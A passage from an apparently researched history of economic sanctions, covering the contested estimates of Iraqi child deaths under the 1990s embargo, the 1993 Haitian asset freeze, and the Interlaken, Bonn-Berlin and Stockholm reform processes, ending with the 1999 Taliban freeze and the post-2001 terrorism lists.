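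Bellamy was comparing Iraq with an Iraq that had never gone through the Gulf War, the uprisings or the embargo. About 100,000 of the half million deaths in her estimate depended on assuming that earlier progress would have continued. Yet The Independent reported that some 500,000 Iraqi children had died since the Gulf War, though it noted that the survey did not specifically blame trade sanctions for the crisis. Others left out that caveat. They also had an earlier estimate in mind. According to the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), a New York advocacy group had concluded in May 1996 that sanctions had caused over 500,000 extra child deaths. The two totals seemed to confirm each other because they were similar and came from different surveys, but the Iraqi government had supplied interviewers for both.

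Not everyone accepted the highest figure. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) gave a conservative estimate of 300,000, which it noted was far below the Iraqi government's claim. But hardly anyone outside the field doubted that child mortality had at least doubled.

### What later surveys found

The first challenge came in 2005, when the Oil-for-Food inquiry's working group on health estimated only 45,000 to 68,000 extra child deaths between 1991 and 1996 and suggested that the Iraqi government might have tampered with UNICEF's data. The group's evidence was poor. It relied mainly on Iraq's 1997 census, which had asked women how many children they had borne and how many survived, but not when any had died. Some women had not said how many survived, and the group assumed that most of them had lost no children.

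Better evidence came from three birth-history surveys covering the whole country. The first, in 2004, reached about 21,000 households with funding from the UN Development Programme and technical help from Norway. Its organizers thought at first that mothers were leaving out children who had died, so they sent interviewers back to every household with a shorter questionnaire. UNICEF and Iraqi authorities surveyed 18,000 households in 2006 and about 36,000 in 2011. According to Dyson and Cetorelli, all three surveys put the under-five mortality rate in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000 live births, about a third of the earlier figure.

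Dyson had already set UNICEF's national rates beside those from the 2004 survey. The two series differ before 1991 as well, but much less:

| Year | 1999 survey | 2004 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 61 | 41 |
| 1990 | 66 | 36 |
| 1991 | 118 | 38 |
| 1995 | 119 | 38 |
| 1998 | 126 | 44 |

In 2006 Dyson still trusted the 1999 survey. He called the suspicion of tampering "far-fetched", because faking such data would have taken considerable expertise, and he estimated 670,000 to 880,000 extra child deaths between 1991 and 2003. With two more surveys available, Dyson (2009) concluded in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* that the government had probably manipulated the data. By 2017 he and Valeria Cetorelli considered the manipulation beyond doubt.

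They argue mainly from the agreement among the later surveys. They add that the government wanted the sanctions lifted and had people in a position to falsify the results. The 1995 survey had already recorded deaths that mothers did not confirm when foreigners attended the interviews. The 1999 data are also consistent with falsification. The rate stayed high after 1991 only in the centre and south, while in the north, where UNICEF ran the fieldwork, it fell from 128 in 1991 to 68 in 1993. Most of the reported rise was among babies under one year old, who would be the easiest children to invent.

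This is strong evidence that the 1999 figures were badly wrong, and weaker evidence about who falsified them and how. Dyson and Cetorelli cite no order, witness or altered questionnaire, and they cannot tell whether the falsification happened during the interviews or when staff entered the data. UNICEF had not released the data when they wrote. The UN nevertheless changed its child mortality estimates in 2009, and raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 from 57 to 70 years.

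### Could the later surveys have missed the deaths?

Some researchers and campaigners still defended the earlier numbers. Blacker, Ali and Jones, who had calculated the excess deaths, answered the Oil-for-Food inquiry's criticism in *A response to criticism of our estimates of under-5 mortality in Iraq* (2007). GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a reply to Dyson and Cetorelli from a Geneva campaign group, stresses the survey's large sample, the careful testing of its questionnaire and UNICEF's alertness to manipulation. These were reasons to trust the survey in 1999, but they don't explain why three later surveys contradict it.

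Dyson had offered such an explanation in 2006, before he changed his mind. The government's food ration began in September 1990, and a family that lost a child could keep the child's share by not reporting the death. This gave mothers a reason to hide deaths from interviewers, starting at about the time that deaths rose in the 1999 survey's data. On this account, mothers in the 2004 survey reported about 60 percent as many deaths for the 1980s as mothers in the 1999 survey did, but only 32 percent as many for 1991–98.

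The same mothers, however, would have had at least as much reason to hide deaths in 1999, when their families depended heavily on the ration and the interviewers in the centre and south worked for the government that supplied it. The 1999 questionnaire, unlike the 2004 one, began with the total number of children, and it asked about little else. Better questions could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why the 1999 survey found three times as many deaths. For the explanation to hold, mothers would also have had to hide a similar share of their children's deaths from three separate survey teams over seven years.

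The later surveys probably miss some deaths. If the 1999 survey was right about the 1980s, and mothers in 2004 left out the same share of deaths from every period, raising the 2004 rates to match gives an average of about 63 for 1991–98, almost exactly the rate before the embargo. Correcting for ordinary under-reporting therefore still doesn't produce the doubling.

A short rise in 1991 is harder to rule out. The critic Emersberger, in an exchange with Spagat, pointed out that one of the surveys Spagat relied on went back only to 1993. The 2011 survey also has less data on 1991, because its oldest respondents, aged 49, were only 29 that year. The three surveys that Dyson and Cetorelli use all suggest a slight increase in 1991, and a brief surge during the war and the uprisings would not be surprising. But even if the International Study Team was right about those months, its estimate of 46,900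 deaths is less than a tenth of the half million.

Emersberger's better argument was that a flat death rate was itself a failure, because child mortality was falling in comparable countries. In Saudi Arabia, for example, UNICEF's figure fell from 44 in 1991 to 26 in 1998. He estimated that Iraq would have had about 100,000 fewer child deaths between 1990 and 2002 if it had kept improving. The two Blacker estimates differ by 100,000 deaths, which suggests a similar loss over eight years, since the difference is the number of extra deaths if Iraq's progress merely stopped.

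Spagat agreed that sanctions had probably slowed the decline in child mortality, but he declined to estimate their share. Iraq was already falling behind before the embargo, since its rate was lower than Saudi Arabia's at the start of the 1980s and slightly higher by the end. The 100,000 is therefore a rough figure for stalled progress from all causes. Dyson and Cetorelli go too far in the other direction when they call the sanctions "a very small part" of the troubles that Saddam Hussein brought on Iraq. Their surveys show how many children died, but not how much of the stalled progress, or of the country's other hardship, was due to the embargo.

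### The harm that is better documented

Before the Gulf War, oil provided about two-thirds of Iraq's national income and nearly all of the government's budget. The export ban cut off most of that money. According to MERIP, by 1993 the economy had shrunk to less than a fifth of its 1979 size. Part of that fall came from the war with Iran in the 1980s and the bombing in 1991, but losing its main source of income for six years would have made Iraq much poorer even without them. Inflation then sharply reduced the value of wages. GICJ, drawing on an account by the former UN official Hans von Sponeck, puts average pay at $5 to $25 a month.

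Poorer families ate less. Before 1990, Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food and had some 3,300 calories a day available per person. Dyson reproduces estimates that the ration supplied 1,300 calories a day in 1991 and about 1,100 in 1995, with perhaps 500 more from the market and other sources. By 1995, UN agencies in Iraq were reporting "pre-famine conditions", according to Human Rights Watch's *Explanatory Memorandum Regarding the Comprehensive Embargo on Iraq* (2000). The ration rose to more than 2,000 calories after Oil-for-Food supplies began to arrive, but von Sponeck's figures show that one in five young children in the centre and south were still malnourished.

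Water and health services also got worse. Baghdad's water supply fell by 55 percent between 1989 and 2003. Sewage entered rivers that people drank from, and Garfield named diarrhoea and respiratory infections as the main causes of child death. Hospitals lacked equipment and medicines. In August 1999 the Security Council's sanctions committee was holding up orders worth about $500 million, many of them for electricity, water and sanitation.

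Some of this evidence also passed through Iraqi officials, who had the same motive to exaggerate as in 1999, but it doesn't depend on a single survey. The loss of oil exports was easy to observe from abroad, and international aid workers could see the damaged treatment plants for themselves. The death rate can also stay fairly steady during severe hardship. The ration prevented mass starvation, and the government got better at evading the sanctions.

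### War, embargo and government

The bombing, the embargo and the government's own decisions often worsened one another's effects. In 43 days, 90,000 tons of bombs wrecked power plants and water systems. The embargo then kept Iraq from earning the money for repairs and delayed the spare parts. If a child fell ill from dirty water in 1995, both the bombing and the embargo had probably contributed. Garfield attributed about a quarter of the deaths he estimated mainly to the war and most of the rest to sanctions, but the reliability of that division depends on the reliability of his model.

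The Iraqi government's choices also did harm. It rejected the first relief offers, was slow to distribute medical supplies, and refused to order special foods for malnourished children. The ration also included infant formula for mothers who could not breastfeed, which probably encouraged bottle-feeding when the water was often contaminated. There was too little formula, and some mothers fed their babies sugar water instead. When the UN and Iraq agreed on Oil-for-Food, they let families take ordinary food instead of formula. About three-quarters did so until the option was dropped.

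Officials and researchers tried to separate these causes by comparing the north with the rest of Iraq. Rubin, speaking for the State Department, argued that child deaths were falling in the north under the same sanctions, so Baghdad must be to blame for the rise elsewhere. Cortright made a milder version of the argument in 2001. But the north was not a fair comparison. MERIP estimates that it received about two-thirds of the $1.2 billion in foreign aid between 1991 and 1996, for some 3.5 million of Iraq's 22 million people. That is about $230 a person, compared with $22 in the rest of the country. The north also had better farmland and busy cross-border trade. UNICEF said that Oil-for-Food was too recent to explain the difference.

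If the 1999 figures for the centre and south were false, Rubin's argument has a more basic problem, because there was no large rise there to blame on Baghdad. A UN panel on humanitarian conditions had reached a more defensible judgment in March 1999, before UNICEF published its results. It accepted that outside causes did not account for all the suffering, but concluded that Iraqis would not have been in such need without the prolonged sanctions and the war.

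### What people did with the numbers

In May 1996 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children and whether the price was worth it. "We think the price is worth it," she replied, without disputing the figure. The number came from Zaidi's first letter, which she did not correct until more than a year after the interview. Many people in the Muslim world took Albright's answer as proof that Washington knew about the deaths and accepted them. That August, Osama bin Laden cited 600,000 dead Iraqi children in a declaration of war against the United States.

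UN staff were divided over the embargo. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq resigned in protest, Denis Halliday in 1998 and von Sponeck in 2000. Halliday left before UNICEF's survey, so its figures cannot have been his reason, but both men had worked in Baghdad and could see the poverty for themselves. Bellamy accepted sanctions as a legitimate tool but asked governments to design them so that they did not hurt children. In January 2000, Human Rights Watch called for a restructured embargo.

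Supporters of the invasion used the same deaths to justify war. In March 2003 the American foreign policy writer Walter Russell Mead wrote that ten more years of containment would kill at least 360,000 Iraqis, including 240,000 young children. Tony Blair, who had taken Britain into the war as prime minister, told a public inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 under Saddam Hussein to 40, and he attributed the fall to Saddam's removal. But the figure of 130 came from the discredited survey, whose data the Iraqi government may have falsified to get the sanctions lifted. The newer surveys put the rate at roughly 40 both before and after the invasion.

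The correction weakens one argument for targeted sanctions, because reformers can no longer claim that narrower measures would have saved hundreds of thousands of children in Iraq. A government that believes it faces a serious danger might accept causing hardship in the target country, but not the deaths of half a million children. The case for reform is still good, because the embargo made millions of people poorer and sicker, and much of the ban on civilian goods did little to keep Iraq from rearming. Iraq was also able to feed its people through a national ration system that it set up within weeks. An embargo on a country that couldn't do the same could kill many more people.

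A government under sanctions gains from exaggerating the harm, and the governments that impose them gain from playing it down, so neither should control the figures. Garfield complained in 1999 that nobody had set up adequate monitoring when the embargo began. Regular surveys by interviewers who did not work for Baghdad could have exposed the false figures years earlier and shown which shortages were doing the most harm while there was still time to fix them.

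## The Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm meetings, 1998 to 2003

By the late 1990s many governments agreed that sanctions should target rulers instead of the public, but they had little experience freezing named people's money. An early attempt, against the officers who had seized power in Haiti, had gone badly. Between 1998 and 2003 Switzerland, Germany and Sweden brought diplomats, officials and scholars together to work out how to do this better.

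### The freeze on Haiti's officers

The Haitian army overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide on 30 September 1991. Within days President George H. W. Bush froze the Haitian government's assets in the United States, but not the private accounts of the officers and the businessmen who backed them. That October the American ambassador publicly threatened to freeze the assets of the coup's backers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. May Freeze Assets of Haitian Coup Backers*. A State Department official then told Congress that his staff were compiling names, according to the same newspaper's *U.S. Seeks to Freeze Assets of Suspected Haiti Coup Backers*, and he announced the plan to Congress again in November 1992. The Treasury issued its first list of individuals on 4 June 1993, 20 months after the coup.

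The June freeze covered the accounts of 83 people, according to The Seattle Times' *Poorly Enforced Sanctions Botch U.S. Embargo Of Haiti* (1994), which printed the findings of a Miami Herald inquiry. The Bank of Boston checked the accounts of Philippe Biamby, the army's chief of staff, and found about five dollars. Everyone on the list had had more than a year and a half of public warning, so Biamby may have moved his money, though he may never have kept much there.

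In July 1993 the army's commander, Raoul Cédras, signed an agreement to bring Aristide back, and at the end of August the United States suspended its sanctions. Clinton (1993) explained in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Haiti* that the Haitian government's property stayed frozen until officials released it case by case, but the listed individuals got theirs back at once. In October armed men backed by the army and police stopped American military trainers from deploying, and on 18 October the United States reimposed the freeze, 48 days after lifting it. It put only 16 of the original 83 people back on the list, having decided that it lacked evidence against the others or that they were now being helpful. A new list of 41 names also included new targets.

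Money that had left the United States was hard to follow. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 841* (1993) ordered all states to freeze the funds of the "de facto authorities in Haiti", including funds held through entities they owned or controlled. But it named nobody, so a bank in Zurich or Panama would have had to decide which of its customers counted as the authorities, and it was doubtful whether a businessman who had paid for the coup qualified. The Clinton administration promised to seek a worldwide freeze if Cédras had not stepped down by 15 January 1994, but did not do so when the deadline passed.

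Meanwhile the United States kept lengthening its own list. In January 1994 the Treasury added 523 officers, the entire officer corps of the Haitian armed forces. An order in the Federal Register (1994) extended the freeze in May to all officers' immediate families, and in June Clinton extended it to any Haitian national living in Haiti. The June extension meant officials no longer had to decide whom to name, but it also gave up the distinction between rulers and public that had justified the freeze. By then Clinton was demanding that the three top military leaders give up power, and in September, with the three still in office, he sent troops.

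Lawrence Pezzullo, the former American envoy, believed that sanctions had worked only once, in the summer of 1993, when Cédras agreed to negotiate. He credited the ban on arms and petroleum. The freeze on individuals had begun less than three weeks before that ban, so it may have helped, but nobody can separate the effects of the two. Haiti is therefore good evidence that a slow freeze by one country achieves little, but it doesn't show whether a fast freeze by many countries would have done better.

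### Interlaken: words that a bank can apply

Switzerland was an unusual sponsor for UN sanctions reform because it was not yet a UN member, but it applied the Council's sanctions voluntarily and its banks managed a great deal of foreign money. In 1997 it began a dialogue among experts on whether the Council could aim financial sanctions at particular people. SECO, the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, dates the two main seminars, both held in Interlaken, to 17–19 March 1998 and 29–31 March 1999. Further meetings took place in New York. The Watson Institute at Brown University turned the results into *Targeted Financial Sanctions*, a manual published in 2001.

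Jenö Staehelin, the Swiss observer at the UN, presented the manual at the UN Security Council's *4394th meeting* (2001) on 22 October. He said that officials from governments, regional bodies, central banks and the UN Secretariat had taken part, along with private bankers and academics. The bankers' participation mattered because banks would do most of the work of carrying out the sanctions, and the bankers knew which instructions a bank could follow. The participants drafted definitions and passages the Council could reuse in its resolutions. They also listed the legal and administrative powers a government needs to carry out a freeze, and discussed what the UN would need to do to monitor one.

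Reusable wording matters because small differences in wording determine what a bank does. Resolution 841 covered "funds", while an American order of the same year covered "all property and interests in property", which included houses and boats. Under the American rules, the Treasury told one homeowner that he could not sell his house. The owner of a similar house in a country that copied the UN's narrower term might well have sold it and left with the money. Norway's ambassador, Ole Peter Kolby, welcomed the manual because its terms matched the definitions the financial sector already used.

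The wording now in use shows what a good freeze clause has to settle. *Recommendation 6*, published by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, sets out the international standard for freezing terrorists' money. Countries must freeze "without delay" the funds "or other assets" of anyone whom the UN or the country itself has listed. They must also make sure that nobody supplies a listed party with assets, directly or indirectly. A bank therefore can't give a listed man a new loan, and a customer can't pay him through his cousin. Part of this wording predates Interlaken, since Resolution 841 already forbade supplying the Haitian regime "directly or indirectly". The greater improvement is that the duty now applies to a list of names instead of a description such as "de facto authorities".

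A name alone may not be enough for banks to identify the target of an asset freeze. Sue Eckert, an American sanctions researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the UN had once listed a man as "Big Freddy" and given only his country as further detail (testimony published by openparliament.ca). Banks cannot search their records for a nickname, so they could not enforce the freeze. Eckert added that UN listings have improved a good deal since then and include passport details and dates of birth where the UN has them.

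Even with a ruler's full name and passport number, a bank can't find an account he holds through somebody else. If a general puts his savings in a company and makes his brother-in-law its director, the general's name may appear nowhere in the bank's files. Staehelin therefore considered it essential to identify the beneficial owner, meaning the person who actually profits from an asset, whatever name is on it. Swiss banks already had to ask about this, he said, and Switzerland wanted other financial centres to require the same. A freeze fails if the money can move to a bank that doesn't ask, but Switzerland also had a commercial interest in common rules, because a financial centre with strict rules loses customers to centres with lax ones.

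Governments also need legal authority to order a bank not to pay a depositor, because a deposit is a contract and a customer whose bank refuses to pay him can normally sue. In Resolution 841, the Security Council told states to apply the sanctions regardless of earlier contracts and licences. The United States could do so under its emergency powers law, but many other countries had no such law. Ibrahima Fall, the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Political Affairs, told the Council that many member states lacked the legal and institutional capacity to carry out its sanctions, and he pointed to Interlaken's work on model legislation as a remedy.

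### How a freeze works in practice

A hypothetical Haitian colonel has two accounts in Miami in October 1993, one in his own name and one belonging to a trading company he secretly controls.

The Treasury needs grounds to list him. Clinton's *Executive Order 12872* (1993) allowed it to list people who had obstructed the UN's resolutions, its mission to Haiti or the July agreement, people who had contributed to the violence, and anyone who had given money or other support to either of these groups. The order did not require a trial or conviction.

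Once the Treasury decides to list the colonel, it has to tell the banks. Clinton's order took effect at 11:59 p.m. on the day he signed it, which left almost no time to move money, but it contained no names. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Haitian Transactions Regulations General Notice #2* (1993), dated 20 October, notified the public of blocked individuals. The official gazette printed the 41 names on 1 November. If the colonel's bank had relied on the gazette, he would have had two weeks to empty his account.

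The bank then compares the list with its customer records, and it can easily match the wrong person or miss the right one. In the Haitian case, officials confused Paul Pascal, a pastor, with an army lieutenant of the same name. At the government's request, the Bank of Boston froze the account of a Jean-Claude Dominique. He was not in the army, and he had died by the time the bank finished checking. A bank that requires an exact match will avoid freezing the pastor's account but may miss a colonel whose name it has spelled differently. Dates of birth help with both problems, if the government has them.

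When the bank finds the colonel, it blocks his account, and he can no longer withdraw or spend the money. A tenant who owes him rent may still pay it into the blocked account, as Clinton (1994) explained in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*. The order also covered property that entered the country later and accounts at American banks' foreign branches. A New York bank's London branch therefore had to block the colonel's money, while a British bank in London could go on serving him unless Britain ordered otherwise.

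The company account is harder to identify. The order covers the colonel's interest in it, but the bank will block the account only if it knows or suspects that he is behind the company. If the bank asked about beneficial owners when it opened the account, it can check its file for his name. Otherwise the account will probably stay open until an investigator or a business partner reveals his connection to it.

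A frozen account still needs managing, especially if it contains investments. Swiss banks today report the value of the assets they have frozen to the government every year, according to SECO's *FAQ Interpretation of articles of UKRO* (2024), which covers the Swiss sanctions over Ukraine. If a company automatically pays a cash dividend on frozen shares, the bank can book it. If the owner has to choose between cash and new shares, the bank needs permission before it acts on that choice, which stops listed people from managing their portfolios during a freeze.

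Such permission is called a licence. The American order allowed the Treasury to license otherwise forbidden transactions, and the Treasury used this power widely in the Haitian case. It let Aristide's exiled government spend from frozen state assets and let charities keep supplying their projects. It also licensed American firms to keep trading with Haitian assembly plants, an exception that a senior State Department official later called "a very bad idea". It approved imports of mangoes after one grower argued that his Haitian trees had American branches grafted onto them. Licences keep a freeze or an embargo from doing pointless harm, but each one encourages others to apply.

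A firm that ignores the rules risks a fine. The United States collected $540,000 from 136 violators of the Haitian sanctions, or about $4,000 each, which was less than a large company would lose by giving up a good customer.

The colonel gets his money back when the government takes him off the list or ends the sanctions. On 31 August 1993 it had released every listed individual, including those whose conduct had not changed. The October order gave people who thought they had been listed by mistake no right they could enforce against the government, so they had to persuade the officials who had listed them. People on the UN's al-Qaeda and Taliban list had no ombudsman before December 2009, when the Security Council decided to create the post, according to the Swiss government's *UN sanctions*.

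### Arms, travel and aircraft

Germany had agreed in 1998 to continue the Swiss initiative. Its meetings, known as the Bonn-Berlin process, ran from 1999 to 2000 and dealt with arms embargoes and with bans on travel and flights. The government asked the Bonn International Center for Conversion, an independent research organization, to run them. The participants again included diplomats, UN staff, academics and businesspeople, and this time the organizers invited non-governmental organizations from the outset. The resulting handbook contained model resolutions for arms embargoes and travel sanctions, each with a commentary, and advice on how states should carry them out. It also suggested ways to monitor and enforce arms embargoes. Dieter Kastrup, the German ambassador, told the Council that the handbook was the work of experts and not official German policy, though his government largely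 agreed with it.

A bank can carry out a financial freeze from a desk, but a travel ban needs border guards and consulates with an up-to-date list, and an arms embargo needs customs officers at every crossing. Hans Dahlgren, a Swedish state secretary who had once chaired the Council's sanctions committee on Sierra Leone, recalled standing on that country's border with Guinea. Smugglers could break the oil embargo, he said, "just by taking another road through the jungle". Jamaica's ambassador, Patricia Durrant, pointed out that arms embargoes were perhaps the Council's most common sanction and also among the most frequently violated. Better drafting can stop an exporter from claiming that helicopter parts aren't arms, but it can't make up for a lack of border guards.

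Travel bans are easier to enforce, because the target has to show a passport, but they are also easy to abandon. After the Haitian coup, the United States suspended the visas of 29 people it accused of involvement. By June 1993 only one of those suspensions was still in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Imposes New Sanctions on Haiti Junta*. The new ban that month covered about 100 Haitians, or several hundred including their families. Slow decisions do less damage to a travel ban than to an asset freeze, because targets can move money abroad before a freeze begins but can't protect a right of entry that way. A travel ban still depends on the target wanting to travel, as Wallensteen had observed of Saddam Hussein.

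### Stockholm: getting states to carry it out

By the time Switzerland and Germany presented their manuals at a meeting in October 2001, the Council had a fair amount of model wording. Dahlgren announced at the same meeting that Sweden would organize a third process, on how states should implement and monitor targeted sanctions. The Swedish government put Uppsala University's Department of Peace and Conflict Research in charge, and Wallensteen coordinated the work. According to Uppsala University's *The Stockholm Process*, about 120 experts took part, starting with a full meeting at Gimo in April 2002. They worked in three groups, and the organizers presented the results to the Council on 25 February 2003.

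Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson edited the final report, *Making Targeted Sanctions Effective* (2003). It was not binding, and the Uppsala researchers took responsibility for its content because the participants had not agreed on everything. It started from the premise that a sanction passes from the Council and its committees to governments, their agencies and private firms, and that the weakest of them determines how well it works. Haitian businessmen had already shown this by moving their money to countries where no freeze applied.

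Much of the advice to the Council was about what to do before adopting a resolution. Wallensteen and his colleagues wanted it to settle its purpose and its targets from the outset, and many participants recommended an early assessment of the likely effects. Once the sanctions were in force, expert panels should investigate violations in depth and meet the highest standards of evidence. A panel that accuses a president of smuggling diamonds on the word of one rival gives governments a reason to ignore its findings. The editors also called for a database of past experience at the UN Secretariat and a bigger budget for sanctions work.

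The advice to governments was more elementary, because many of them had not covered the basics. Each should have a contact point for the UN, staff trained in customs and financial controls, and a law that allows it to apply the Council's decisions. The report offered a model law in two versions, one for common law countries and one for civil law countries. It also included a questionnaire for governments to describe their measures and say what help they needed. A poor but willing government might well use it to get that help, but the independent panels were the more important proposal, because a government that secretly lets a warlord keep money in its banks has no reason to answer truthfully.

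Wallensteen and colleagues assumed that targets would adapt to evade sanctions and that sanctions would have to adapt in turn. They divided the work into planning, operation and follow-up, and gave separate advice for each type of sanction. They put defining the target precisely first, since a vague definition leaves the target's relatives and front companies free to act for him. They also suggested isolating listed people socially and politically in their own country. They advised the Council to expect a target to retaliate against neighbours who enforce the sanctions, and to be ready to compensate or reward those neighbours. Haiti illustrates why neighbours may need inducements. Fuel smugglers crossed the Dominican border throughout the embargo, and American officials had to hold high-level talks to encourage the Dominican government to cooperate.

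### What the Council took up

The UN Security Council began to borrow from the Swiss and German work before either manual was finished. At the resumed debate on 25 October 2001, Durrant said that the Council had drawn extensively on the preliminary results for its sanctions on Ethiopia and Eritrea, Sierra Leone, Liberia, and the Taliban in Afghanistan. The team monitoring sanctions against UNITA in Angola was testing some of Interlaken's recommendations by tracing the rebels' financial transactions. The Swiss and German models therefore had influence in later years, although no Council vote records it.

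The Council did much less about its own institutions. In April 2000 it set up a working group of its members to recommend general improvements, and by 2001 the group had a draft report that referred to the Swiss and German meetings. The Council did not act on the draft for months, and Ukraine's ambassador, Valeriy Kuchinsky, complained of "prolonged foot-dragging". In December 2003 the group reported that its members agreed on many issues but not on how long sanctions should last or how they should end.

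The open-ended export ban on Iraq had made the question of how sanctions should end urgent. A freeze without an end date likewise gives a listed official little incentive to comply. Several governments wanted every sanction to expire unless the Council renewed it. A permanent member that has secured sanctions against an enemy has good reason to resist this, because it could no longer keep them in place by vetoing their removal, and another permanent member could end them by vetoing their renewal.

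France's proposal for a permanent monitoring body also met with more praise than action. Until then the Council had appointed a new panel of experts for each set of sanctions, and the French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, described the resulting waste. The panels visited the same countries and asked the same questions, and some experts had to change their travel plans to avoid arriving just behind colleagues from another panel. The same arms trafficker, Victor Bout, appeared in every report. Britain, Norway and Ukraine spoke in favour of a permanent unit. Fifteen months later, the Stockholm report still listed the idea of a special UN sanctions coordinator "for further discussion". In 2014 another group of governments sponsored a High Level Review of UN Sanctions, which built on all three processes and also concentrated on implementation.

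### Early doubts

Even sympathetic observers distinguished between whether a freeze could be carried out and whether it would change anything. The UN Secretary-General reported in 1999, in a passage archived by Global Policy Forum, that the Swiss seminars had established the technical feasibility of targeted financial sanctions, but that their "efficacy remains to be tested". The academic study *Using Economic Sanctions to Prevent Deadly Conflict* was more hopeful, calling asset freezes an under-used, "precision guided" measure that could hurt leaders without similarly injuring civilians. But it also warned that the right targets are hard to identify and isolate.

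Mauritius was the most sceptical of the Council members who spoke. Its ambassador, Jagdish Koonjul, said that most sanctions had not achieved the desired results and gave five reasons. Their objectives were unclear, and some governments read them more broadly than the Council had intended. Some states defied them, others lacked the means to enforce them, and the sanctions did more harm than good. Manuals could help with the first two problems and perhaps with the lack of means, but they could not stop a government that preferred to trade with the target.

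Koonjul also wanted the Council to increase sanctions in stages. This is sensible for a trade ban, because the target can still avoid the worst of it by giving way. Staging an asset freeze would repeat the mistake made in Haiti, where the people next in line could see from each stage that they should move their money. A sender that wants gradual pressure can begin with a travel ban or an arms embargo and keep its plans to freeze bank accounts secret.

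Staehelin conceded that financial sanctions alone would not force a government to change its behaviour, and said they belonged in a wider political strategy. But he also said that the necessary concepts and techniques now existed and that the remaining obstacle was mainly political will. This seems too optimistic, given that Fall, speaking the same day, listed experts the UN urgently needed, on subjects from customs and illicit diamonds to international finance. A country without a trained financial regulator can't freeze an account properly, however willing it is. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001) gave a more balanced account a month later in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*. They credited the Council with significant improvements but thought that rivalry among the permanent members, poor compliance by states and the UN's lack of monitoring capacity had undermined these improvements.

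The reformers also disagreed about what would count as success. Kastrup told the Council that the only measure was "a halt to unacceptable behaviour". Kolby wanted sanctions to "change or restrict" the behaviour of elites, rebels and terrorists, so he counted constraint as well as coercion. His standard suits the financial measures better, because many of the people the Council was listing by then, such as the leaders of UNITA and the Taliban, were unlikely to surrender to regain access to their money. But it is also much easier to meet, since those imposing sanctions could claim success after freezing any amount of money.

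### How much of the reform was due to Iraq?

Accounts of targeted sanctions often treat them as a response to the suffering in Iraq, and the two were connected. By October 2001 the embargo on Iraq was the only comprehensive UN embargo still in force, so diplomats who spoke of the harm such sanctions were doing to civilians almost certainly meant Iraq. Durrant said that many Council members no longer found comprehensive sanctions acceptable, and that the turn to targeted ones was partly a response to criticism of the humanitarian effects of comprehensive sanctions. Campaigners in the NGO Working Group on Iraq proposed targeted financial sanctions as part of an alternative to the embargo and cited the Interlaken process.

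Yet Iraq was only part of the reason for the move to targeted financial sanctions. The United States froze the accounts of Haiti's officers in June 1993, and the Security Council froze Libya's foreign bank accounts that November, according to a list of UN sanctions archived by Global Policy Forum. Both freezes came before the first claim, in 1995, that half a million Iraqi children had died. Interlaken also began before UNICEF's survey seemed to confirm that claim. The reform therefore did not depend on figures that later proved false, although earlier reports from Iraq must have influenced some participants.

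Nobody at the meeting on 22 October 2001 mentioned Iraq by name. This may have been tact, since the Council was then disputing the plan that became Resolution 1409. But the speakers' examples came from elsewhere, mostly from African wars in which rebels sold diamonds and bought guns. An embargo on a whole country makes little sense against a rebel movement, because it would punish the government that the rebels are fighting. The Council would have needed targeted measures for these wars even if the embargo on Iraq had harmed nobody.

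Several speakers also worried about losses outside the target country. A broad embargo hurts neighbouring countries that depend on trade with the target, and the UN Charter gives them only a right to consult the Council about their difficulties. Fall cited problems in applying that provision as a reason to improve sanctions. Governments that cared little about Iraqi civilians could still support narrower sanctions to protect their own exporters.

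The methods that made it practical to freeze individuals' assets came largely from the fight against money laundering. Through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries had established, governments were already pressing banks to learn who their customers were and where their money came from. A bank that knows this can find a general's account in much the same way as a drug dealer's. At the resumed meeting, Britain suggested that the next step after Interlaken should be similar guidelines for financial sanctions, with a check on how well each country followed them.

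The Iraq embargo gave governments a strong reason to stop using embargoes but no model for what to use instead. Even the reformed Iraqi sanctions of 2002 restricted goods and did not target named officials. The manuals were first used on a large scale against terrorist financing. Switzerland and Germany presented them to the Security Council less than six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council had just ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money, and the French ambassador predicted that Interlaken's results would be "immediately useful".

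## Mass use of asset freezes and the court challenges after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 turned the asset freeze from an occasional measure against rulers and rebels into a routine one against people suspected of financing terrorism. The Security Council already had a procedure for this, because it had ordered a freeze on the Taliban's money in 1999.

### From the Taliban to terrorism suspects

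In 1999 the Taliban, the Islamist movement that controlled most of Afghanistan, was sheltering Osama bin Laden. The United States had indicted him over the 1998 bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. On 15 October the Council demanded in Resolution 1267 that the Taliban hand him over for trial. If the Taliban refused, all states were to freeze its funds and ground its aircraft from 14 November.

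The vote was unanimous, but the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999) records some unhappiness. Nancy Soderberg, for the United States, said the measures would not harm the Afghan people. Malaysia's ambassador, Hasmy Agam, answered that ordinary Afghans were bound to suffer because the Taliban administered almost every part of daily life. He voted in favour "with a heavy heart". A freeze on bank accounts also does little to a movement that lives on opium cash. The representative of the Afghan government that the Taliban had driven from Kabul welcomed the blow to the Taliban's finances, but said their money came mainly from drug trafficking.

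The resolution also gave the Taliban 30 days to move whatever it did hold abroad. In 1999 the Council was trying to coerce the Taliban, so it had to announce the sanctions before imposing them, though the delay looks careless after Haiti. The Council also specified exactly how the sanctions would end, which it had never managed to do for Iraq. They would stop once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had given up bin Laden, but the Taliban kept him.

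In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates, including al-Qaeda. A committee of all fifteen Council members kept the list, and after September 2001 it added names quickly. By the end of the decade the list had around 500 entries. If a government proposed a name and no other member objected within a short deadline, every state had to freeze that party's assets. All fifteen members had to agree to remove a name, so the government that had proposed it could keep it there indefinitely.

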